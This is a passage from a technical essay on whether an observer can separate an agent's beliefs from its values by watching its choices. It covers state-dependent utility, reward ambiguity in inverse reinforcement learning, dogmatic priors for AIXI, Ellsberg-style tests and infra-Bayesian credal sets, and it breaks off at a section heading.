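The lopsided learner's utility looks contrived, because it depends on which coin is in play and the learner never sees that directly. It also breaks the rule that utility scores histories. An observer might hope that enforcing the rule would block the exchange, but a similar exchange works with histories in place of hypotheses. Multiply the utility of each history by

(probability of the history under the old mixture) / (probability of the history under the new mixture).

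When the learner averages this utility under the new mixture, the new probabilities cancel, leaving the old expected value. If the learner's actions affect what it observes, both probabilities are conditioned on those actions, so the factor does not depend on the policy that chose them.

In a game of two tosses, a learner with the lopsided prior would value every policy as the even-handed learner does if it multiplied its final score by 0.68 after two heads, by 1.92 after two tails, and by 1 after one of each. In longer games, the tosses reveal which coin is in play, and the factor approaches 0.625 or 2.5. The rule about histories therefore makes no difference in the long run, and in short games only changes the factors.

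Fixing the payoffs blocks the exchange. If every correct guess is worth one point, a learner with the lopsided prior will guess heads after one tail, and the even-handed learner will guess tails. The ambiguity can return if the observer knows only that correct guesses of heads all have one value and correct guesses of tails all have another. A learner with the lopsided prior that values them at 0.54 and 1 point should guess heads only when the probability of heads is above 0.65. This happens exactly when heads are ahead, so the learner behaves just like the even-handed one. Nayebi's method for recovering an agent's transition probabilities avoids this problem because the observer sets the payoffs of the bets.

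### What counts as a constant outcome

Decision theorists call this the problem of *state-dependent utility*. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage considered an agent that ranks *acts*, which assign a consequence to every possible state of the world. He proved that if the ranking satisfies certain axioms, the agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility, with a unique probability distribution over the states. Many people concluded from this that choices reveal beliefs.

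The uniqueness holds only if each consequence has the same utility in every state. In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli (2021) applies the exchange to Savage's setting, with states in place of hypotheses, and concludes that every agent satisfying the axioms could have the same uniform prior. Stricter axioms of the same kind wouldn't identify the prior, because the original and exchanged descriptions produce identical rankings of acts.

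Savage's approach treats some outcomes as having the same value in every state, and the probabilities it yields depend on which outcomes are treated this way. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane illustrated this in 1990 with currencies, and Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a simple numerical version. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a bet on some event and an equal bet against it when both pay in one currency. If that currency has constant value, the event has probability 1/2. Suppose also that a second currency is worth the same as the first if the event happens and twice as much if it doesn't. When bets pay in the second currency, the agent values a bet against the event twice as much as an equal bet on it. An observer who treats the second currency as constant will therefore conclude that the event has probability 1/3. The agent's preferences are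 the same in both cases, and they give no reason to treat one currency rather than the other as constant.

Some consequences may not make sense in every state. *Context-dependent Utilities* (2015) criticizes Savage's assumption that, for every consequence, some act produces it in all states. For example, it is hard to imagine an act that results in a pleasant walk in the sunshine in a state where it rains.

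The exchange between prior and utility can even affect the hypothesis class. Baccelli notes that an agent will ignore a state if it considers the state impossible or if it thinks its actions there don't affect its utility. An observer can therefore add any hypothesis to a description of the learner, with any prior weight below one, by making the learner's utility constant under that hypothesis.

The exchange is less of a problem for conclusions about goals. Because all the factors are positive, it preserves how the agent ranks consequences in every state that affects its choices. Baccelli notes that it also preserves the agent's attitude to risk within each state. The lopsided learner prefers correct guesses with both coins, so an observer who confuses it with the even-handed learner still gets the sign of its goal right. The contrarian learner, which prefers wrong guesses, differs because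 its beliefs and utility are both reversed.

### Acts that influence the state

In 1961, the economist Jacques Drèze proposed that an observer can separate an agent's beliefs from its values by looking at its choices, if the agent can influence which state occurs. An agent that tries to bring about one state over another shows which state it prefers, and ordinary bets can't show that.

Suppose the guesser must press one of two buttons before the game. The first sets the chance of the heads-leaning coin to 90%, and the second does the same for the tails-leaning coin. The even-handed learner is indifferent between the buttons. The lopsided learner prefers the second, because correct guesses with the tails-leaning coin are worth four times as much. To remove this difference, the observer would have to adjust the lopsided learner's beliefs after each button as well. For the second button, the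 exchange requires weights of 0.1/0.625 = 0.16 and 0.9/2.5 = 0.36, which can't be probabilities because they add up to 0.52 instead of one.

Baccelli generalizes this argument. Each act that influences the states comes with its own probabilities, which must still add up to one after the exchange. If there are as many linearly independent lists of probabilities as there are states, every factor must equal one, so the beliefs are unique. But three acts may not be enough for three states. In one of Baccelli's examples, the acts give the states the probabilities (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), (1/8, 1/2, 3/8) and (1/12, 2/3, 1/4). The second list is the average of the other two, so it adds no new condition. Dividing the three states' probabilities by 1/2, 1 and 3/2 gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), which explain the choices equally well if the utilities are multiplied by the same factors.

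The proof also assumes that influencing the state doesn't reduce the agent's utility, or reduces it equally for every act. Without an assumption like this, the ambiguity returns. Baccelli describes an agent that values money in proportion to its amount and gives three states the probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. One bet pays 49, 25 or 1 depending on the state, and the agent values it at 25. In another description, the agent believes that choosing this bet changes the probabilities to 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35, and its utility for the bet is the square root of the payoff. The expected square root is 5, so the agent again values the bet at 25. In this second description, the agent thinks it can improve its chances, but the effort of doing so reduces what it gains. Because both descriptions fit, the observer can't identify the agent's attitude to risk either.

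Edi Karni developed Drèze's idea further in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, where the agent receives a signal, then chooses an action that influences some effect, together with a bet on that effect. Some bets make every effect equally good for the agent. Under Karni's axioms, an observer can recognize these bets from the agent's choices, and so define "constant" without relying on a convention. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, instead asked what the agent would prefer if the states had specified hypothetical probabilities. If the agent's values are the same in the hypothetical and actual cases, the observer can infer those values from the hypothetical choices and then infer the agent's beliefs from the actual ones.

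These proposals are hard to apply to a learner's prior over environments. The learner's actions change what happens within an environment, but usually not which environment it is in. A large hypothesis class would also require very many independent ways to influence which hypothesis is true. If the utility can depend on the learner's own actions as well as its observations, such influence doesn't help, because the exchange for histories can assign a different factor to each sequence of actions.

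Worst-case reasoning is less exposed to the problem because different acts have different worst cases, so a worst-case reasoner evaluates them with different probabilities, as an agent that influences the state would. Schervish, Kadane and Seidenfeld give an example with two states. Decision *a* loses 0.5 units of a currency in the first state and 2 in the second, while decision *b* loses 1 in both. An agent that minimizes its largest loss in this currency chooses *b*. A second currency is worth 0.5 units of the first currency in the first state and 2 in the second. Measured in the second currency, *a* loses 1 in both states, while *b* loses 2 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so the agent would choose *a*. Its choice can therefore show which currency it treats as constant. For an infra-Bayesian learner, the exchange always works between hypotheses, but it may fail between the distributions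 inside a single credal set.

### Rewards that leave behavior unchanged

Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoids having to infer the agent's beliefs by assuming that both the agent and the observer know how the environment works. This leaves only the reward unknown, but many rewards can still fit the same behavior. Ng and Russell, who formalized inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, had to address the fact that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. One early remedy was to choose the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This convention excludes the zero reward, even though the observed behavior is no evidence against it.

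*Potential shaping* gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ for each step it has to wait. Along any path, the potential added on entering a state cancels the one subtracted on the next step, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't change.

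For example, take a household robot with a discount factor of 0.9, and give the kitchen a potential of 10 and every other room a potential of zero. The robot gains 9 points for entering the kitchen, loses 1 for every step it spends there, and loses 10 when it leaves. If it leaves on the next step, that loss, discounted to the time of entry, is 9. If it stays forever, the discounted losses also add up to 9. Either way, the losses cancel the gain, so these rewards don't change the robot's behavior, although an observer might take them to mean that it likes entering kitchens and dislikes being in them.

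Amin and Singh (2016) distinguished two kinds of ambiguity, which Armstrong and Mindermann summarize. *Representational* ambiguity comes from adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive number, and is harmless because the agent still ranks everything in the same order. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when two rewards lead to the same behavior in the environments observed so far but to different behavior in others. An observer can remove it by watching optimal agents in a sufficiently complete class of environments.

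Sometimes two environments are enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) consider an agent much like the Boltzmann-rational one, with a known amount of randomness. In suitable units, its policy satisfies

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × E[V(s′) | s, a],

where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s and V(s) is the value of being in s. The observer knows π but not V, and every choice of V gives a reward that explains the behavior. One number per state therefore remains free. In a second environment with the same reward, the observer gets another expression for each r(s, a), with different transition probabilities and different values. Setting the two expressions equal gives one equation for each combination of state and action. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant.

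This works because the reward depends only on the state and the action. Suppose that, in the first environment, the robot always reaches the kitchen when it tries to. The observer can then attach the 9 extra points to the attempt. If the kitchen door is stuck in the second environment, a robot with this reward will keep pushing the door to collect 9 points each time, so its behavior will show whether the observer was right. But if the reward can also depend on where the robot ends up, the observer can attach the points to arriving in the kitchen. Potential shaping then leaves behavior unchanged however the doors work, and no second environment with the same discount factor will reveal it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows these more general rewards and finds structure in the ambiguity that narrower definitions of reward miss.

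An observer may learn even less from moving a learner to a second environment. The learner's policy already specifies what it will do after every history, and the learner chose all those actions using the same prior, so the observer sees another part of the same policy. The equations above apply only to an agent that knows the environment has changed and how the new one works.

### When the planner is also unknown

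So far, we have assumed that the agent chooses well given its beliefs and goals, or makes mistakes of a known kind. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They define a *planner* as any function from rewards to policies. A person's planner includes all their biases and mistakes. The observer knows the whole policy and wants to find the planner and reward that produced it.

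Every reward fits every policy, since a planner could ignore the reward and output the same policy regardless. The observer might therefore prefer simple explanations, measuring the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that specifies them both. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The planner always produces this policy, and the reward is zero.
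- The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.

The proof has two steps. Applying a planner to its reward gives the policy, so no pair that explains the policy can be much simpler than the policy. Each absurd pair consists of the policy plus a few short instructions, so it can't be much more complex than the policy. A similar argument shows that any plausible pair has an opposite that is about equally simple. The opposite pair reverses the sign of the reward and uses a planner that reverses it back before planning. For example, a person who tries to be happy and often fails can also be described as trying to be miserable and failing much more often.

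If every reward remains possible, then whatever someone does to help the agent, there is a reward for which their regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

"About as simple" means within a constant, which depends on the programming language. The theorem would fail in a language designed to express the true explanation in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict it to languages that can express operations such as reversing a sign in a short program. This restriction is reasonable, but small differences in length can still matter. A prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit makes an explanation with ten extra bits about a thousand times less likely. Simplicity might therefore favor one explanation quite strongly, but which one would depend on the details of the language.

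The paper also argues, but does not prove, that the explanation people would accept is much more complex than the absurd ones. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for various goods. A full account of human planning would have to specify the size of this effect, which seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and individuals change their minds, so a sensible explanation has to include judgments that the behavior doesn't determine.

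The argument is weaker for some artificial systems. A short search procedure combined with a short scoring rule could produce very complicated play in a board game, so the true planner and reward might be the shortest way to specify the policy. But the absurd explanations can use the same short program to specify the policy, so they would be nearly as simple. Simplicity would then barely distinguish the true explanation from the absurd ones, whereas for people it could favor a wrong explanation.

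Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting running time as well as program length doesn't remove the absurd explanations if the planner can read the reward's code. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three absurd pairs, but an observer could still balance the complexity by using one of these pairs in some states and another in the rest.

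People still infer each other's preferences all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake, and that a machine would need such assumptions too. The assumptions may not have to be exact. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the planner caused large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate model reduced them. How much error is acceptable depends on how the observer will use the inferred reward.

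Another reply is to look at how the agent makes its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one combination of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. One possible program for Alice estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. Another estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half, because Alice loves Bob and wants him to win. Both programs call, but reading the program would show which one Alice is using, as long as its variables mean what their names suggest.

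### Priors that enforce a policy

Describing a learner by a hypothesis class, a prior and a utility fixes the planner, since the learner maximizes expected or worst-case utility. This doesn't avoid the problem raised by the theorem about planners, because strange beliefs can have the same effect on behavior as a strange planner. The two versions of Alice, for example, both plan rationally but differ in their beliefs and goals. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of prior can change a rational agent's behavior.

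AIXI, devised by Hutter, is an idealized agent that extends Solomonoff induction to decisions. It maximizes its expected discounted reward under a mixture of all environments that a computer could simulate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and policy values are rescaled to the same range.

Leike and Hutter start with any policy a computer could follow and with ξ, AIXI's mixture under some ordinary prior. They construct an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after any deviation. They then combine ν and ξ in the proportion 1 to ε, where ε is a small positive number, and call the result a *dogmatic prior*.

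While the agent obeys, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so no observation can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains 99% sure that deviating would be a disaster. The value of deviating is therefore at most ε/(1 + ε), or 0.0099, even if deviating leads to the maximum reward whenever ν is false. The value of obeying is the chosen policy's expected value under ξ. As long as this is above ε, obeying is the only optimal action.

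An observer can describe a guesser that always guesses tails as an agent that wants to guess correctly and believes that if it ever guesses heads, the coin will land against all its later guesses. If the coin keeps landing heads, the agent's expected reward from guessing tails may fall below ε, and the theorem no longer guarantees that it will guess tails. But for any finite number of rounds, the observer can choose an ε small enough to keep the agent guessing tails throughout, because the expected reward never reaches exactly zero. The same construction works for an agent that wants to guess incorrectly, so the observer can explain the same guesses with the opposite goal.

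This prior gives every computable environment some weight, so it is non-dogmatic in the sense used for learnable classes. That doesn't guarantee learning here, because the class contains traps and so isn't learnable. Low Bayesian regret doesn't rule out such a description either. The chosen policy has zero regret in ν, which holds 99% of the weight, so its Bayesian regret is at most 0.0099 however badly it does in ordinary environments.

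Leike and Hutter consider dogmatic priors unnatural, partly because specifying one requires a program for the chosen policy. But any description that lets us compute the learner's behavior must contain about as much information as the policy. A description with a dogmatic prior adds only an ordinary mixture and a penalty for deviating from the policy, so a preference for short descriptions may not rule it out.

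A dogmatic prior cannot deter an agent that cares only about its next reward, because the threatened punishment comes later. Leike and Hutter also note that AIXI would explore more with an extra component that made it try actions it would avoid under its prior, although some of those actions could be very harmful. A dogmatic prior also fails to hold back an agent that cares more and more about the distant future, in a class of environments where the current state determines what can happen next and the agent can always recover from its mistakes. A Bayes-optimal agent for such a class will eventually do nearly as well as possible. An observer who assumes such a class can therefore rule out a dogmatic explanation for a learner that never improves. If the learner does improve, the observer learns little about its prior, since any non-dogmatic prior on the class would lead to the same result.

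## Telling a set of models from a single prior

A learner that avoids risky options might be an infra-Bayesian preparing for the worst case in a set of possibilities. It might also be an ordinary Bayesian that thinks bad outcomes are likely or strongly dislikes them. A single cautious choice fits both accounts, so an observer has to compare several choices to tell them apart. A Bayesian that is pessimistic about one bet must be optimistic about the opposite bet, but an infra-Bayesian can be pessimistic about both.

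### Ellsberg's urns

The standard comparison comes from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) describes a version with two urns of 100 balls each. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B holds only red and black balls, but people aren't told how many of each. A bet pays $100 if the ball drawn from an urn has the chosen color. People tend not to care which color they bet on, but they prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B.

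Suppose a learner gets one point for winning, and its credal set for urn B contains every chance of red from 0.3 to 0.7. A bet on red then has a worst-case chance of winning of 0.3, and so does a bet on black, since the chance of red could be as high as 0.7. A bet on urn A is worth 0.5, so the learner prefers it to either bet on urn B.

A Bayesian could have either preference alone, but not both. If it gives red a probability of 0.3, it prefers urn A to a bet on red, but it must then give black a probability of 0.7 and prefer a bet on black to urn A. To prefer urn A to both bets, it would have to give red and black probabilities that are each below one half, but the two must add up to one.

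State-dependent utility can disguise a Bayesian's prior, but it can't produce this pattern. Let a state specify the color of both balls, and let w(s) be the prior probability of state s times the utility gained by winning in that state. A bet is worth the sum of w(s) over the states where it wins. In every state, exactly one of the two bets on urn A wins, and so does exactly one of the two bets on urn B. Therefore

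V(A red) + V(A black) = V(B red) + V(B black) = the sum of all w(s).

A learner with a single prior gives the two bets on urn A the same total value as the two bets on urn B. If the bets on urn A are equally good, each is worth the average of the two bets on urn B, so it can't be better than both. The infra-Bayesian learner violates this equality, because it values the bets on urn A at 1 in total and those on urn B at 0.6.

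### Suspicious Bayesians

A Bayesian can still show the Ellsberg pattern if it thinks the draw depends on its bet. Suppose it is certain that someone will fill urn B after hearing the bet and will make the chance of winning 0.3. That is a single ordinary environment, and it gives the same values as the credal set. The test therefore assumes that the agent believes the draw doesn't depend on its bet. Sealing the ball in a box before the offer makes this assumption more plausible, though the agent may still suspect that someone predicted its bet and chose the ball accordingly.

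Letting the agent flip a fair coin to choose which color to bet on, after the ball is in the box, can help an observer tell the two apart. This plan wins half the time whatever the ball's color, so the infra-Bayesian values it at 0.5, while the suspicious Bayesian still expects to win with probability 0.3. But if an infra-Bayesian's hypothesis also lets the color respond to the bet, it too will value the plan at 0.3, and the observer again can't distinguish them.

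Randomizing also limits what an observer can learn from any single problem. If an agent can randomize freely and its credal set is closed and convex, the minimax theorem implies that its worst-case policy is also optimal for a Bayesian whose prior is some distribution in the set. Statisticians call that distribution the *least favorable prior*. It gives red a chance of 0.3 when the choice is between urn A and a bet on red, and 0.7 when the alternative to urn A is a bet on black. The evidence against a single prior comes entirely from this difference between the two problems.

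Combining the problems can therefore remove the evidence. Suppose the experimenter offers a choice between urn A and a bet on urn B, and flips a coin to decide whether that bet is on red or black. Always taking the bet on urn B wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so a learner that evaluates whole policies in advance has no reason to prefer urn A. To see the Ellsberg pattern, the experimenter has to restart the learner for each offer and make clear to it that no other offer was possible.

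### Other kinds of ambiguity aversion

Economists call a dislike of unknown probabilities *ambiguity aversion*, and worst-case reasoning is only one model of it. In the *smooth ambiguity* model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005, the agent has a weight μ(P) for each possible distribution P. It works out its expected utility under each distribution, applies a concave function φ, and averages the results:

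V = the sum over P of μ(P) × φ(E[U | P]).

Because φ is concave, the agent dislikes bets whose prospects vary a lot between distributions. *Variational preferences*, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini proposed in 2006, keep the worst case but add a penalty c(P) for implausible distributions:

V = the minimum over P of (E[U | P] + c(P)).

With a penalty of zero inside a credal set and infinity outside it, this becomes ordinary worst-case reasoning.

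The table compares four learners that are each indifferent between red and black. The variational learner's penalty is 1.25 × (p − 0.5)², where p is the chance of red. The smooth learner puts equal weight on p = 0.3 and p = 0.7, and its φ is the square root. The table shows its values converted back into points.

| Learner | One-point bet on red | Half-point bet, value doubled | One-point bet plus a sure point, less that point |
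|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, even prior | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Credal set [0.3, 0.7] | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Variational | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Smooth | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

All the learners except the Bayesian show the Ellsberg pattern. The variational learner matches the credal set at full stakes but becomes less cautious when the stakes fall, because the penalty doesn't shrink with them. The smooth learner is unaffected by the stakes but becomes slightly less cautious when it also receives a guaranteed point. An observer should therefore vary both the stakes and the guaranteed point. Even so, a smooth learner can come arbitrarily close to worst-case reasoning. If φ(x) = −e^(−αx) and α is 20, it values the one-point bet at 0.33, and this value approaches 0.30 as α grows.

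The smooth model's designers meant μ to represent the agent's beliefs and φ its attitude to ambiguity. *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference* (Epstein, 2010) uses Ellsberg-style thought experiments to challenge that separation, and argues that it is unclear how the model differs behaviorally from multiple priors. The model's defenders reject this criticism. The smooth model's foundations rely on what Epstein calls second-order acts, which are bets on which distribution is true. If someone will eventually count the balls in urn B, the smooth learner's bets on the count can reveal its weights. A learner whose only hypothesis is the interval [0.3, 0.7] has no such weights. It would see no value in betting that red balls are in the minority or that they are in the majority, since each bet is certain to lose for some proportions in the interval.

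### What a full ranking of bets reveals

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove how much an observer could learn from an agent's ranking of every possible act, where an act assigns a lottery to each state. They assume that the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and that one act is at least as good as another if its lottery is at least as good in every state. Two more axioms describe the agent's caution. *Certainty-independence* requires that mixing two acts with the same constant lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which is better. The variational and smooth learners in the table violate this axiom. *Uncertainty aversion* requires that a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. For example, the learner with the credal set values the bets on red and black at 0.3 each, but values an even mixture of them at 0.5.

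An agent that satisfies these axioms maximizes its worst-case expected utility over some closed convex set of priors. The utility is unique except for its zero point and unit. The set of priors is also unique unless the agent is indifferent between all acts.

The set is unique because choices can distinguish any two candidate sets. If two sets differ, one contains a distribution P that the other lacks. Since the other set is closed and convex, some act has a lower expected utility under P than under any distribution in that set. The act's value therefore differs between the two sets, and comparing the act with suitable constant lotteries shows which value is right.

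For urn B, the values of two bets are enough to find the interval. A bet on red is worth the lower end, and a bet on black is worth one minus the upper end. With three colors, bets that simply win or lose may not be enough. For example, one set might contain every distribution that gives red, black and green a probability between 0.2 and 0.5 each, and a smaller set might contain only the weighted averages of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). Under both sets, a bet on one color is worth 0.2 and a bet on two colors is worth 0.5. But an act that pays one point on red, two on black and nothing on green is worth 0.7 under the larger set and 0.8 under the smaller one.

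Like Savage's theorem, this one assumes that constant outcomes have the same utility in every state. *A Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility* (Hill, 2019) replaces constant outcomes with two acts, one giving the best outcome in each state and the other the worst. The set of priors is still unique if each of these acts has the same utility in every state. Choices provide some evidence of whether this condition holds, because mixing either act into both sides of certain comparisons must not reverse the agent's preference. For an ordinary Bayesian, this check provides no evidence, because mixing in any act leaves preferences unchanged.

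### What one policy leaves open

A policy shows only the agent's choice from each menu, under a single utility. Distributions that are never the worst case for an available act don't affect the policy. If the learner can bet on red in urn B but never on black, the upper end of its interval for the probability of red could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.

Even a full ranking of bets can't always identify a learner's set of models. A learner might consider only two chances of red, 0.3 and 0.7, without giving them weights. For every bet, this set has the same worst case as its convex hull, the interval from 0.3 to 0.7, because expected utility changes linearly with the chance of red and so is lowest at one end. We therefore can't tell from the learner's behavior whether it also considers a chance of 0.5 possible.

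Sets of environments have a similar redundancy. Diffractor notes in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that adding an environment to a set can be undetectable. For example, an agent chooses 0 or 1, and its hypothesis contains one environment that always responds with 0 and another that always responds with 1. Adding a third environment that copies the agent's choice makes no difference if the agent never randomizes, because for each choice the third environment responds the same way as one of the others. The addition matters if the agent can flip a coin and wants a response that differs from its choice, because a coin flip gets this half the time in each original environment and never in the new one.

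An infra-Bayesian's prior over credal sets is also ambiguous. The average of several sets contains every distribution that can be made by picking one distribution from each set and averaging the picks using the prior weights. Suppose each set is an interval for the probability of drawing a given color from an urn. The even average of [0.2, 0.6] and [0.4, 0.8] is [0.3, 0.7]. Putting weight 0.6 on an exactly even urn and 0.4 on complete ignorance, the interval [0, 1], also gives [0.3, 0.7]. Both priors and the single interval [0.3, 0.7] therefore give the same values for bets on a single draw.

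Bets on several draws can distinguish these descriptions, as they can for ordinary priors. Suppose the experimenter returns the ball after each draw, and each hypothesis requires the chance of red to stay within its interval. A bet on two reds in a row is worth 0.09 under the single interval, 0.10 under the pair of intervals, and 0.15 under the mixture with complete ignorance. But, as with ordinary mixtures, no bet on what the learner will observe can distinguish two priors that have the same average over whole histories.

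Nehring (2016) raises a related objection to inferring beliefs from the maxmin model. A mathematical representation may suggest a psychological explanation, but formal inference from behavior alone can't establish it.

### A standard form for hypotheses

Infra-Bayesianism removes some of these redundancies by giving equivalent hypotheses a standard form. The form also has to describe a learner partway through a history, and a credal set isn't enough for that.

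Diffractor explains why with a game in which an agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called COPY, the agent gets one point for repeating the result. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, the agent gets one point for saying "tails" and nothing for saying "heads". If it lands tails, the agent gets half a point whatever it says. The agent's hypothesis contains both environments. The table gives the worst-case expected score of each plan.

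| Plan after tails | Says heads after heads | Says tails after heads |
|---|---|---|
| Says tails | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Says heads | 0.25 | 0 |

After seeing heads, the agent should give the same answer it would have given after seeing tails. If it ignored the score it could have earned after tails, it would find that both answers have a worst case of zero, and it might abandon its best plan.

An observer can also use this dependence to detect worst-case reasoning. A Bayesian that has seen heads compares the two answers using only its updated beliefs, so what it would have said after tails makes no difference. Suppose an observer announces in advance that the agent's answer after tails will always be "heads", and the agent's answer after heads then changes as the table predicts. No single prior over the two environments explains this change, unless the announcement changed the agent's beliefs.

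To keep track of the branches that didn't happen, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis uses pairs (λμ, b). Here μ is a distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor, and b stores the expected value from branches that observations have ruled out. For a payoff function f, each pair has the value

λ × E[f | μ] + b,

and the hypothesis has the lowest value among its pairs. Suitable sets of these pairs are called *infradistributions*. Their scale is fixed so that a payoff of zero everywhere has value zero and a payoff of one everywhere has value one.

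Many sets of pairs give the same values. The standard form includes every pair that can be added without lowering the value of any payoff function between 0 and 1. Two infradistributions in this form differ only if they give some such function different values. A program can store only the *extremal minimal points*, the pairs it can't discard without changing some value. For urn B, these are the chances 0.3 and 0.7, each with a scale of 1 and b = 0.

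The standard form doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the prior, because an average of infradistributions is also an infradistribution. The standard form also depends on the values of all payoff functions, while a learner with a fixed utility acts on only one payoff function.

### Networks trained to handle the unfamiliar

An early attempt to train ambiguity-sensitive agents shows how hard such agents can be to classify. Training a network with memory on many related tasks tends to produce Bayes-optimal behavior. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) changed this procedure to make agents respond to missing knowledge. They trained 20 networks on urns of red, white and green marbles, then trained another network, the meta-policy, to act on a summary of the 20 networks' estimates of each option's value. The meta-policy's training also included blue marbles, which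 the 20 networks had never seen and tended to disagree about.

In tests with yellow marbles, which were new to every network, agents avoided urns with many yellow marbles if blue marbles had lost them a point in training, and sought out those urns if blue marbles had earned them a point or more. The same method worked in a small grid world where agents collected marbles. Agents trained with good blue marbles picked up more of the unfamiliar gray marbles than agents trained with bad blue ones.

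Grau-Moya and colleagues also explain how to rule out a fixed prior about colors. Suppose an agent avoids an unknown urn because it expects many red marbles, which lose points, and few green ones, which earn them. If the experimenter swaps the payoffs of red and green, the same expectation makes the urn attractive. An agent that avoids the urn both times must have another reason, but it could still be a Bayesian that expects unfamiliar marbles to be bad, whatever their color. This describes the trained agents naturally, because their training maximized average reward on tasks where unfamiliar marbles were in fact bad, or in fact good.

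### An agent with known credal sets

An observer who needs a system that is infra-Bayesian by construction can use the program that Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues released in May 2026 with *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The program stores its beliefs as extremal minimal points, updates them after each observation and chooses the policy with the best worst case. When its belief state held only one pair, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four ordinary two-armed bandits.

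In another bandit, an unknown process chooses the arms' success rates each round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average success rate of at least 0.4. The paper compares it with Bayesian agents that are each certain of one combination of the extreme rates, some of which choose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm. The agent also chooses optimally in a version of Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave an open box containing $1. Taking only the closed box is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. The agent already knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so this experiment involves no learning.

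The most informative comparison uses two arms that succeed 30% and 70% of the time, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, pulling the better arm sometimes loses the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better, but not to whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents in the table choose the action with the highest expected reward.

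| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% sure of risk | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% sure of risk | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% sure of risk | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Bayesian agents with the wrong prior did about as badly when they explored by Thompson sampling, which means acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from their current beliefs. Their median regret was 595.2. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided this failure but had much higher regret when most worlds were safe. The Bayesian agent that was 99% sure of risk matched it on every reported figure, including a regret of 144 at the 95th percentile, so an observer who saw only these figures could not tell the two agents apart.

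Because the program's credal sets are known, it could be used to test identification methods. In the bandit with unknown success rates, an experimenter could offer the agent a choice between the first arm and an arm with a known chance of paying. The agent should switch to the known arm when that chance rises above 0.3. The experimenter could then replace the first arm with one that pays exactly when the first arm would have failed. The agent should again switch at 0.3, and the two switch points together would reveal the interval from 0.3 to 0.7. An observer who didn't know the agent's settings could try to recover them this way, then repeat the test on a Bayesian agent to check for false positives.

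So far, the program handles only problems with finitely many outcomes, small hypothesis spaces and no changing state. Its programmers also wrote the worst-case rule into it, so recovering its credal sets would be easier than finding out whether a trained network follows such a rule.

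## Choosing tasks that reveal what an agent believes

A tester who can set an agent's goals can learn much more about its beliefs than an observer who only watches it pursue its own goals. If the agent pursues the payoffs on offer, the tester no longer has to wonder whether a choice reflects beliefs or values. The tester can then vary one option until the agent switches to another, and work out which belief would make the agent indifferent at that point.

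### Finding the switching point

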